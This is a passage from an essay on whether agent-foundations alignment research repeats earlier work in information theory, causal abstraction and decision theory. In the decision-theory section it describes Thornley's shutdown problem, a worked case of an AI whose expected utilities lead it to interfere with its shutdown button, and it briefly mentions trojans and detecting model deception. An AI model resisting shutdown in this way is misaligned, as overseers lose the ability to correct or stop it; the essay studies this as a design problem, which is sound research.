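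The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so it leaves open the question of how to choose variables. It also doesn't ensure that anyone can compute Alice's latent from Bob's in practice, even though one is a function of the other. This was the critics' point about encoding.

### Common information

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if the two variables are independent given some value that each of them determines. Information theorists had studied the same condition since the 1970s.

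In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can extract separately from related observations and be certain of agreeing on. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives the definition in compact form:

K(X;Y) = the largest H(f(X)) such that f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1

The value f(X) satisfies redundancy exactly. Drawing a line between each value of X and every value of Y that can occur with it sorts the values into connected groups. The most informative choice of f(X) is the *common part* of X and Y, which is the label of the group that contains both of their values.

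A card game shows when this gives a natural latent. A dealer tosses a coin to choose between a pack of 26 red cards and a pack of 26 black ones. Alice draws a card, looks at it and puts it back, and then Bob draws from the same pack after it is shuffled. Each can tell the pack's colour from their own card, and given the colour their cards are independent. Colour is therefore a natural latent, and K(X;Y) and I(X;Y) are both 1 bit. If Alice keeps her card, Bob can't draw it, so their cards are slightly dependent even given the colour. The mutual information rises to 1.057 bits while K stays at 1, and no exact natural latent exists.

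In general, an exact natural latent exists precisely when K(X;Y) = I(X;Y). Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, state as a known lemma that this equality holds if and only if X and Y are independent given their common part. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states the same equivalence. Replacing "common part" with "natural latent" gives Wentworth and Lorell's condition. Wang and colleagues also use an Alice and a Bob, who want to generate related random numbers without either learning more than they should. Talking to each other is enough only if the numbers' distribution meets this condition.

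The idea also appears at the start of a famous 1975 paper by Aaron Wyner (first page reproduced in Tan's 2021 tutorial, *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*). Wyner began with the case X = (X′, V) and Y = (Y′, V), where X′, Y′ and V are independent, so V is an exact natural latent. He wanted to know how far one can describe other pairs this way, with one common part and two private parts.

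None of the five works that Wentworth and Lorell cite is about common information. Their existence condition for two variables repeats a known result, although they offered it only as an aid to intuition. Wentworth's earlier definition by resampling also has a precedent in the same work. For two variables with finitely many values each, resampling never leaves a connected group of values but eventually reaches every part of it, so it conserves exactly the Gács–Körner common part. Even the survey by Chan, Lang and Jenner, which discusses other measures of redundancy, does not mention Gács–Körner common information.

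The question about translation is whether one observer's concepts can be recovered from another's. Information theorists instead asked how much two observers can agree on, or how many bits they need to simulate a correlation. The exact theorem follows in a few lines from facts information theorists already knew, but it puts those facts to a new use.

### What was known about approximate latents

Exact natural latents are fragile, so the approximate theory matters more. The LessWrong post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, which responds to Wentworth and Lorell's paper, connected natural latents to the work of Gács, Körner and Wyner. In one of its examples, X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it, except that 1 per cent of the time a fresh coin toss replaces the copy. Without this noise, the Gács–Körner common information K and the mutual information I are both 1 bit. The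 noise makes every combination of X and Y possible, so K drops to zero, while I only falls to 0.955 bits.

Wyner's own measure works from the other side. It is the least information about X and Y that a latent can carry while satisfying mediation exactly:

C(X;Y) = the smallest I(X,Y;W) such that X and Y are independent given W

It is never smaller than the mutual information, just as K is never larger. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the post gives these values:

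| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| K: what both observers can extract with certainty | 0 |
| I: what one observation reveals about the other | 0.531 |
| C: what a latent needs in order to explain the link completely | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent would make all three equal. According to another lemma that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, the gap C − I is the smallest total redundancy error possible for a latent with exact mediation. Here it is about 0.34 bits. So part of the theory of approximate natural latents already existed too, for the special case in which only redundancy is approximate.

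One recent theorem goes beyond this literature. If a latent includes randomness of its own, the observations can't determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent *stochastic* if X, Y and the latent each mediate between the other two. In August 2025 they announced, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof.

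A year later, Lorell (2026) proved it in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using language models and the proof checker Lean. The total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Readers soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2. If all the errors are zero, the theorem reduces to the claim that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, which is already among the equivalences that Wang and colleagues list. The approximate version is new and took more than a year to prove.

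Earlier reading would probably have helped Wentworth and Lorell most with finding latents in data. Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, had already looked for practical ways to extend Wyner's measure to large numbers of variables. This research continues with *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, which trains a system to separate what several computer vision tasks share from what each needs alone. Wentworth and Lorell also want to find shared structure in data, so these methods would have given them algorithms to try and results to compare with.

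### Condensation

A single natural latent can't describe information that some observations share and others don't. Sam Eisenstat, a former member of MIRI's agent foundations team, addressed this in 2025 with a theory called *condensation*. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) contrasts the theory with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a code has to convey everything. In condensation, someone stores information in pieces and later needs only those relevant to a particular question, as a reader uses a card catalogue to fetch a few books from a library.

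Suppose there are three observations, made of independent fair bits:

- X₁ = (S, A, N₁)
- X₂ = (S, A, N₂)
- X₃ = (S, N₃)

No exact natural latent covers all three observations. Only S can be recovered from each of them, and X₁ and X₂ are not independent given S because they also share A. Eisenstat's theory instead assigns each latent to the set of observations it contributes to. It assigns S to all three, A to the first two, and each N to one.

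A model's score for a set of observations is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any member of the set. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observations. In this model, the score for X₃ is 2 bits, the minimum. Merging S and A into one latent would raise it to 3, because A's entropy would then count as well. A *perfect condensation* has the minimum score for every set.

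Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree, in that corresponding groups of latents determine each other's values. Each group consists of a latent and all the latents that contribute to larger sets of observations containing its own set. A more general theorem covers condensations with imperfect scores. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observation and each of the others contributes to only one.

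A condensation of two observations has the same layout as a system that Robert Gray and Wyner studied in the 1970s. Their encoder splits a pair (X, Y) into a common stream and two private streams. One receiver recovers X from the common stream and the first private stream, and the other recovers Y from the common stream and the second private stream. Wyner's C is the lowest possible rate for the common stream when the total rate of the three streams is the minimum needed to recover both X and Y. Eisenstat extends this layout to any number of observations and asks whether two modellers would find the same parts, which Gray and Wyner did not ask.

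*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes versions of condensation that relax the requirement of perfect scores or replace entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The second change removes the need to start from a probability distribution, but it doesn't by itself resolve the objection about encoding, because the shortest program may take extremely long to run.

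### Causal abstraction

From its name, *causal abstraction* seems to be the closest academic precedent of all. It studies when a simple causal model is a legitimate summary of a detailed one. A well-known difficult case is total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of two kinds, one that promotes heart disease and one associated with lower risk. "Raise the total to 200" is ambiguous because the effect depends on which kind rises. The total may therefore predict heart disease well in a survey but still be a poor guide to treatment.

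Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, building on a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, published a set of definitions in 2019 that rule out such summaries. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and a function ω turns each permitted intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction only if, for every permitted i,

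τ(detailed result of i) = coarse result of ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then summarizing must give the same answer as summarizing and then intervening.

Natural latents don't have to pass this test, because their definition uses only the probabilities of observations. Imagine two clocks that always show the same hour but have unrelated scratches on their faces. The hour is a natural latent, since either clock reveals it and the scratches are independent. This is true whether the first clock drives the second or a radio signal sets both. But if someone turns the hands of the first clock, the second changes only if the first drives it. Causal abstraction therefore has to distinguish two arrangements that are identical in a theory of natural latents.

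Another difference is that Beckers and Halpern's definitions are used to check a proposed summary, while Wentworth wants to know which summaries a mind would find without being given any. So Wentworth did not reinvent causal abstraction, although both theories concern simplified descriptions of a complicated world.

Interpretability researchers need both kinds of answer. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2025) use causal abstraction as a general framework for explaining neural networks. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain group of neurons. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that group's activity with the group's activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the suspicion is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and similar swaps with other numbers should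 work too. Finding a natural latent in the network's activity could suggest where to look, but only an intervention like this would show that the network uses it.

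## The defence that alignment theory asks different questions

Causal abstraction and natural latents look alike but have different purposes. Defenders of agent foundations often make the same argument about the whole field, especially its decision theory. In their view, philosophers ask which act is rational, while alignment researchers ask which procedure to build into a machine. If that is right, a theory can closely resemble an older one without repeating it.

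### Judging acts and building agents

The distinction comes from ethics. A *criterion of rightness* is an account of what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure* is a method for deciding what to do. A utilitarian believes the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but may still want judges to apply the law without calculating anyone's happiness, because judges who did so would make mistakes and lose the public's trust. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales argued that some well-known objections to utilitarianism confuse the two.

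CDT can likewise be a criterion or a procedure. By the criterion, an act is rational only if no other act can be expected to cause more value. The procedure is a program that finds such an act and performs it. Someone can accept the criterion and still refuse to build the program, because installing a program is an act with consequences. If Newcomb's predictor will examine the program before filling the boxes, even an engineer who accepts the criterion should install one that takes only the opaque box.

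Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on the tiling problem with MIRI, used this argument in an outtake from a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In the transcript, *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he describes two disputes. Philosophers disagree among themselves about causal and evidential reasoning, and so do LessWrong users. He thinks the second dispute, about updatelessness, is largely a matter of words. He says causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because doing so would have bad consequences. In his view, the two communities differ over which questions are interesting and what "right" means.

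Buck Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (November 2019) that Christiano's account had resolved some of his worries about disagreeing with the experts. He suspected that most academics were not trying to write a theory that would lead to good outcomes if he built an agent that used it. He also wondered whether Christiano was being too charitable, and asked whether sceptics of updateless theories really agreed that nobody should build a CDT agent. One commenter sympathetic to CDT did agree, knew at least a few others who thought the same, and concluded that AI safety researchers probably had no pressing need to engage with academic decision theory. This conclusion is much stronger than Christiano's, and it follows only if the academic literature contains little about design.

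In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, places the design question within decision theory. Thornley adds a third branch to the traditional two and calls it *constructive decision theory*.

| Branch | Its question | Applied to Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How do actual agents behave? | How many people take one box? |
| Normative | How do rational agents behave? | Is it rational to take one box? |
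| Constructive | How do we want artificial agents to behave, and how can we create ones that do? | Should we build an AI that takes one box, and how would we train it? |

Thornley's example is an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects people to press the button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, and 0.1 if it interferes. If staying on has utility 10 and shutting down has utility 4, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7 and interfering has 9.4, so the AI interferes. Thornley proves theorems of this kind for any agent whose preferences meet certain innocuous-looking conditions. A normative theorist might treat those conditions as requirements of rationality, but a designer can treat them as a list of options, since an AI that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one. The designer then has to find a violation that training can produce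 and that leaves the AI useful.

This version of the defence does not excuse neglecting older work. Thornley (2025) describes constructive decision theory as borrowing from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering.

### Decision theory as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests that the two sides could stop arguing if LessWrong's theorists renamed their subject. The essay adapts a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe, facing two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right box on seeing the bomb. FDT recommends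 taking the left box.

The recommendation comes from comparing policies in advance. Let c be the cost of the cleaning and D the cost of burning to death:

always take the left box: expected cost 10⁻²⁴ × D

take the right box on seeing a bomb: expected cost about c

If the cleaning costs you $100, the first policy is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But many people find the advice absurd because you can see the bomb.

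Schmied agrees with decision theorists that taking the left box is irrational. But before you reached the boxes, you would have wanted to commit to taking it, so Schmied proposes a single "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would study which acts are rational, and commitment theory would study what the great commitment covers. Someone who has made the commitment acts as FDT recommends without having to believe that FDT is the correct account of rational choice. Schmied claims little originality for the substance, and names Meacham's cohesive decision theory as the academic theory closest to FDT.

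In the discussion under Schmied's essay, the academic decision theorist Kenny Easwaran wrote that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions. CDT is about the rational act and FDT about the rational algorithm, and Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. Another commenter thought this meant FDT added almost nothing to classical decision theory, which already makes the same recommendations for someone who commits to an algorithm and then follows it.

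Yudkowsky rejected the commitment reading too. A CDT agent that makes the great commitment becomes what LessWrong users call *Son-of-CDT*, which differs from an agent that follows FDT. Suppose one predictor will examine the agent tomorrow and another made its forecast last week. The commitment can influence only tomorrow's forecast, so CDT recommends committing to take one box from tomorrow's predictor but not from last week's. An agent that follows FDT takes one box from both. Schmied answers that nobody has ever modelled a human being well enough for this to matter. That reply is fair for people, but not for an AI system whose developers keep copies of its earlier versions.

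Schmied offers the commitment view as a way to reconcile the two camps but doesn't hold it, and says it fails because nobody can keep metaphysics out of the argument.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair's defence in *Agent foundations*, published by August 2025, is that his method differs from those of both scientists and mathematicians. He writes that a scientist looks for a theory that explains observations, while a mathematician derives theorems that need not describe anything real. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, powerful agents, but works almost entirely by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. He can't experiment on such agents because they don't exist yet, and building one to learn from it would be too dangerous. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. His model is Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper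 explained what computation is without any experiments.

In a long comment under the post, one reader objected to the comparison, arguing that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and that people remember the elegant scientific ideas that worked and forget the many that did not. The commenter added that a good theory of agents should already apply to humans and to present AI models, both of which Altair could observe. Another reader replied that Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines had also come from thinking about first principles. The commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them.

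This dispute is about whether the research will be useful, and Altair could be wrong about that without having repeated anyone's work. Another remark in his post is more relevant to reinvention. He says the closest he comes to running an experiment is searching for existing papers on the ideas he is developing, or trying out his thoughts on other researchers. If he is right that the answers are already implicit in what people know, some of them may already be in print, which makes searching the literature more important.

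Turing's case supports this. Alonzo Church had published a different definition of computation a few months earlier. When Turing found out, he added an appendix outlining a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. The equivalence became one of the main reasons for thinking both definitions were right.

### Philosophers who had asked about design

Philosophers have asked about agents as well as acts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational and that what the man did under its influence was not. He called this *rational irrationality*. Christiano attributes the same combination of views to causal decision theorists,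 who he thinks would say that the best agent to be, or to build, sometimes acts irrationally.

Gauthier also asked which disposition is best to have, but unlike Parfit he counted the acts it leads to as rational. So by 1986 philosophers had proposed both of the main ways to connect the design of an agent with the rationality of its acts. But the defence is right about a narrower point. Parfit and Gauthier were writing about people, who can change their dispositions only roughly, and neither described a procedure in enough detail to program.

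In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that it is reasonable to ask which kind of agent an engineer should build, but denies that the answer must be an FDT agent. If somebody rewards followers of CDT and punishes followers of FDT, an engineer should not build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to exclude such cases as unfair, but Schwarz found no independent definition of fairness under which FDT always does at least as well as its rivals.

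He also thinks an engineer can get most of FDT's advantages by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its twin each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose the agent follows CDT but minds its twin's sentence as much as its own:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
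|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Agent confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

The agent stays silent because silence is never worse and is sometimes much better. Similarly, a CDT agent with a vengeful streak will refuse to pay a blackmailer. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares about others.

Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz dismisses this because the situation practically never arises. That may be true for humans, but it is much less safe to assume for an AI system whose code others can run. Schwarz has shown that FDT is not guaranteed to win, but his alternative is weakest in the situation that interested MIRI most.

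Answering the engineer's question also requires a measure of success. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes scoring a theory by what happens when everyone in a population has to follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, "personal decision theory". Schwarz prefers to compare how theories do across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test than selfish FDT agents. Alignment researchers who want whatever works best in a machine still have to choose between these measures.

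### Alignment writers who claimed the academic question

The defence is also hard to reconcile with how some of the field's writers have described their work. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper on FDT "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" and presented FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls CDT and EDT the leading "theories of rational action" and offers FDT as a way to solve the counterexamples to both. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), a paper on Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, describes the goal of decision theory as formalizing "the rightness criterion". MacAskill objected that if FDT is really a decision procedure, it is odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT.

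Others in the field reject the defence outright. In the discussion of Shlegeris's answers, a commenter defending MIRI argued that "what makes a decision good in an AI?" and "what makes a decision good in a brain?" are two ways of asking the same question, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The commenter placed MIRI's work in the academic tradition of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, and denied that MIRI's reason for studying decision theory was a fear that someone would build CDT into an AI. Dai argued similarly in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. Dai thinks that settling what "rational" means matters more than making the theory's advice easier to accept, and that it is too early to give up on an account under which an agent should always do what is rational.

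Some critics of FDT also want to keep the questions apart. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* insists that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about how to program an AI. One reader called this an attempt to win by definition. The reader has a point, but a defender of FDT who rejects this definition to answer the charge of error can't then rely on it to answer the charge of reinvention. A paper that offers a new theory of rationality has to be judged against the existing ones, whatever prompted it.

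A writer who asks only about design still has to acknowledge known answers to parts of the question. Wentworth and Lorell asked a new question about translating concepts, but their condition for the existence of an exact natural latent was already known. Shlegeris was unpersuaded by FDT's critics, but he guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing references to Fisher and Gauthier were "completely legitimate".

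### A test for the defence

It is more useful to judge the defence for one piece of work at a time, though people on both sides tend to accept or reject it for the field as a whole. The defence holds for a piece of work if the older theory, applied directly, leaves the new question unanswered and the new work answers at least part of it.

"Directly" means that a specialist in the older theory could get the answer by filling in the details of the new case, without proving a new theorem or adding a new principle. The first condition rules out work that only puts an old answer in a new setting. The second is necessary because open questions are easy to find, and mentioning one doesn't make a paper original. The older theory's answer still counts if the newer writers dislike it. The two sides then disagree about the same question, and the newer writers need an argument against the older answer.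 The test doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking, and passing it doesn't excuse missing citations.

For **updateless decision theory** (UDT), the new question is what rule a designer should give a machine whose program others can read, copy or simulate. In counterfactual mugging, a designer who expects the machine to meet the predictor can compare the possible programs before the coin toss, so even CDT recommends installing one that pays. For situations the designer has not foreseen, the machine needs a general rule, and Wald and Meacham had already supplied one: follow the plan that looks best from the prior. The older theories therefore answer this part of the question, and the defence fails for the updateless half of UDT.

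Next, suppose that the predictor made its forecast before the designer started work, by studying an identical program elsewhere. A designer who follows CDT reasons that nothing can now change the forecast, and installs a program that takes both boxes. UDT recommends taking only one. CDT also answers this question, so the defence fails again. Dai's answer may well be better, but Dai has to argue for it, as any other critic of CDT would.

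The older theories leave a gap when the program itself has to reason and has access to its own code. It must compare outputs that it will not give, and EDT then requires dividing zero by zero. UDT fills part of this gap. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the program, the copy returns whatever the program returns, so only two cases need comparing, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Hofstadter's superrationality had already linked identical reasoners, but only when they faced the same choice from the same position. If the predictor has only a rough model of the program, UDT needs probabilities that nobody has said how to compute. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Schwarz and MacAskill, deliberately avoids the related problem of saying when two algorithms are the same. The defence therefore holds for UDT only where exact copies of a program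 have different roles.

The new question in research on tiling agents is how an agent can approve a successor before seeing any of its proofs, when the successor reasons in a formal system as strong as the agent's own. Older work leaves this question open. Löb's theorem rules out only one way of justifying the approval. Feferman's progressions, applied directly, give only a chain of ever weaker successors, and Schmidhuber's guarantee rests on axioms that his machine cannot justify.

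Fallenstein's endless chain and parametric polymorphism each answer part of the question, but neither handles every goal an agent might have. A logician who knew only Feferman's results would have had to invent something new to reach them, so the defence holds for both, but not for the finite chain.

This defence holds less well for the later research on agents that reason with probabilities. Good's theorem already covers a successor that has the same goals and prior but knows more. It does not settle cases where a predictor is present, for which Demski and colleagues have sketched conditions.

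## Publishing and citing habits behind the repeated work

Asking a new question does not explain why an author overlooked existing answers to parts of it. The most detailed account of how AI safety researchers come to repeat earlier work concerns interpretability, a different branch of alignment, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Interpretability researchers experiment on real systems and far outnumber agent foundations researchers, so the account is evidence about agent foundations only where the two groups share habits, such as publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

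### Casper's charge against interpretability research

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in February 2023, as part of a twelve-part series, that the AI safety interpretability community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several older lines of research. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than concentrate on reading. To show how much they might miss, he pointed to a survey of interpretability that he had helped write. Only four of its 21 subsections relied heavily on the community's own work, and only one covered the community's favourite subject, "circuits", which are small groups of connected neurons.

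His longest example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic* and attributed them to *superposition*, in which a network spreads one feature across many neurons. Casper answered that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had studied the problem in 2012 under the name *entanglement*, and that a large literature on disentangling networks had followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how a network represents words with several meanings. In 1989 Simon Thorpe had studied how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, under the name "distributed coding".

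Casper did not think Olah's group was ignorant of the disentangling literature. Their 2020 article mentions it briefly, without a citation, and he found their later discussion of it much more thorough. He objected that two groups were working on the same problem under different names, so people trained in one could easily miss the other's results.

Several readers thought the charge too strong. One said that groups of scientists often have different names for the same idea, and that the names can reflect real differences in interpretation. The reader added that, with hindsight, a critic can find earlier work similar to almost any paper. Casper had not pointed to an older paper on entanglement that made the same points and ran similar experiments. Another reader disputed his claim that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting *trojans*, hidden behaviours that an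 attacker trains a model to show in response to a certain cue. Deception doesn't reliably make a system behave very differently, so a trojan detector could miss it.

A third reader defended reinvention itself. People don't see everything that follows from what they know, so restating a familiar idea can reveal a consequence they had missed. Working out a result from scratch teaches the method as well as the answer.

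Casper, who posts as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but said it had not been in this case. He thought the new terms had caused "generational confusion and insularity", and said they had confused him too. He also argued that the disentanglement literature had produced several valuable methods for building interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

The first reader replied that different vocabularies within one community are normal. Harm comes when a group is so cut off from the rest that it wastes effort, and to prove that, a critic should show that someone claimed a result as new when another paper already contained it. Casper's evidence about superposition doesn't meet this standard, because it establishes only a shared problem. Garrabrant's two-bit test for causal direction is a better example, because Peters and colleagues had already published the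 same test.

### The argument about scholarship in 2011

LessWrong users had been arguing about reading and citing for more than a decade by then. In *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship* (2011), Muehlhauser told them to "catch up before you speak up". Among his examples of neglected work was formal epistemology, a branch of philosophy that applies mathematics to belief, induction and choice. These topics were central to LessWrong, but in Muehlhauser's experience most readers had never heard of the field. He still rated the site's scholarship above that of most communities.

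One reader replied that reaching the state of the art in a field can take so long that a community like LessWrong might not exist if everyone had to do it first. Another worried that long reading lists kept young people with interesting ideas from speaking. A third looked up the two books Muehlhauser had recommended and found them expensive and unreviewed. This reader searched the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* for the authors' names instead and found a group of relevant articles.

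Muehlhauser's *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) argued that Less Wrong's standard views belonged to a movement that W. V. Quine had shaped in the 1960s. Quine regarded philosophy as continuous with science. Yudkowsky had written that he knew of no central source for the kind of philosophy he wanted, which was based on reducing the mind to its workings. Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers worked this way.

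Yudkowsky replied that he had invented his positions as his work on AI required them and looked for the nearest philosophical equivalents afterwards. He said the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purposes, and that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify". Muehlhauser agreed that this is sometimes true.

A small calculation shows when it is true. Let r be the hours needed to invent a result, m the hours needed to adapt an existing version, s the hours needed to search, and p the probability that the search finds one. Searching first saves time on average if

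s < p × (r − m)

If inventing a result takes 100 hours, adapting an existing one takes 20 and searching takes 8, then the search is worthwhile when the chance of finding the result is above 10 per cent. If inventing it takes only an hour, the search is never worthwhile. Garrabrant's definition of "ensure" is one line long, so he lost little by not looking it up. Wentworth spent years on the theory that led to natural latents, so even a small chance of finding common information would have justified several days of searching. However, someone who has not read a literature has to guess the chance of finding a result there.

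The calculation also leaves out the reader's time. In March 2011 Dai distinguished between studying earlier work, citing it, and rebutting the parts that are wrong. Dai thought that citing was mostly a way to signal competence, and that writers could skip it if their audience already took them seriously. On some topics there was also little to cite. For *The Nature of Offense*, Dai had found only one earlier article, in a popular online magazine. A reader replied that citations make an argument easier to check, because without them a critic has to find the relevant literature from scratch. The reader's argument is better, because leaving out the references saves the author a few hours but adds those hours to the work of every careful reader.

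Another reader defended isolation, arguing that philosophy sometimes advances when people work out the consequences of their assumptions instead of debating them. This reader thought that isolation leads to mistakes and reinventions but also to new ideas, and that engaging with others too early can reduce all three. That is a reason to read the literature late, as Yudkowsky said he did, but it doesn't justify publishing without reading it.

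These exchanges were mainly about philosophy, which many LessWrong users considered nearly worthless. That attitude may help explain why Dai's first post on UDT cites no philosopher of planning. It doesn't explain why people who respected mathematics overlooked work in statistics and information theory, where the closest precedents for factored sets and natural latents are found. When Muehlhauser listed the logician Alfred Tarski among philosophy's useful contributors, for example, Yudkowsky replied that he knew Tarski as a mathematician and had acknowledged the debt.

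### New names and informal publication

An author who wants to read the earlier work may still not find it, because searching for a result usually requires knowing what other people call it. A search for "natural latent" won't lead to Gács and Körner's "common part". Even Chan, Lang and Jenner missed it in their survey of related fields. One reader of Casper's post described new terminology as a valuable resource that LessWrong users had been spending "very frivolously".

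A new name does less damage if the author also gives the old one. Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames gave readers the older term "Chu spaces" but not "game forms".

Forum posts also make it easy to leave out references that an author knows. *Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation of a neural network by replacing activity that should not matter if the explanation is right. A reader of Casper's post asked whether the method's inventors had overlooked the work of Atticus Geiger and colleagues on causal abstraction. One of the inventors replied that they had known the work well, thought their own method was importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite it in their Alignment Forum post. They planned a formal paper where they could correct this.

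Some people in the field have seen little reason to write formal papers. In 2011 one critic asked why the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, should pay for the time and trouble of journal publication if most readers found its papers on its own website. The critic added that journals restrict what authors can say and often force them into awkward wording. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) reports three reasons that David Krueger heard from safety researchers outside universities for avoiding the usual machine learning venues:

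- everyone they want to talk to already works with them;
- they don't know how to write machine learning papers;
- they are too busy, and nobody wants to.

The first reason matters most for reinvention, because the people most likely to recognize an old theorem are specialists the author has never met. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for the agent foundations team Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. The Alignment Forum also admits new members only after they have earned the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An information theorist could still point out a precedent in a LessWrong comment, but only if they read the site.

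Researchers also say that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. That delay is a serious problem for someone testing the latest AI models, but it is a weaker reason to avoid academic publishing in agent foundations, where theorems about provability or independence do not go out of date. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years may still feel they cannot spare the time.

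Formal publication does not reliably catch missing precedents either. Schwarz pointed out several for functional decision theory as a referee, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in a leading journal with the same omissions. Forum readers sometimes identify earlier work too, as Ramana Kumar did for Cartesian frames, but later authors may never see these corrections because they are in comment threads.

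### How often other scientists repeat one another

Repeated discovery is common in every science. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that *multiples*, discoveries that two or more people make independently, are the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 of them. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three people in 51 cases, and as many as nine people in two cases. About a fifth of the multiples occurred within a single year, but about a third were spread over ten years or more. Merton noted that several earlier writers had separately arrived at the theory of multiples.

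The twelve-week gap between Meacham's draft and Dai's post is therefore unremarkable, and even the twelve-year gap between the test by Peters and colleagues and Garrabrant's test has many parallels. But a list of discoveries made more than once can't show how often repetition happens, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a model based on pure chance. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples, and several may reach for the same one. The expected number of apples that exactly k men reach for is approximately

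1,000 × 1 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. This gives 368 apples that nobody reaches for, 368 with one man, 184 with two and 61 with three. The last two figures are close to Merton's 179 and 51. Of the 632 apples that anyone finds, 264, or 42 per cent, have more than one finder, although none of the men has been careless.

In the same model, one more blindfolded man arriving after the first thousand has a 63 per cent chance of reaching for an apple that someone has already found. MIRI's researchers were in a similar position when they turned to logic, probability and decision theory. Academics had studied these subjects for decades, so the researchers could repeat some of that work without having unusually bad habits.

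Unlike the blindfolded scientists in the model, real scientists can read earlier work. The model explains why a new group should expect to repeat results if it doesn't search the literature, which makes searching more important for such a group. It can't show whether agent foundations repeats more than comparable academic fields do. A critic's list of examples can't show this either, because critics choose the cases that look repeated.

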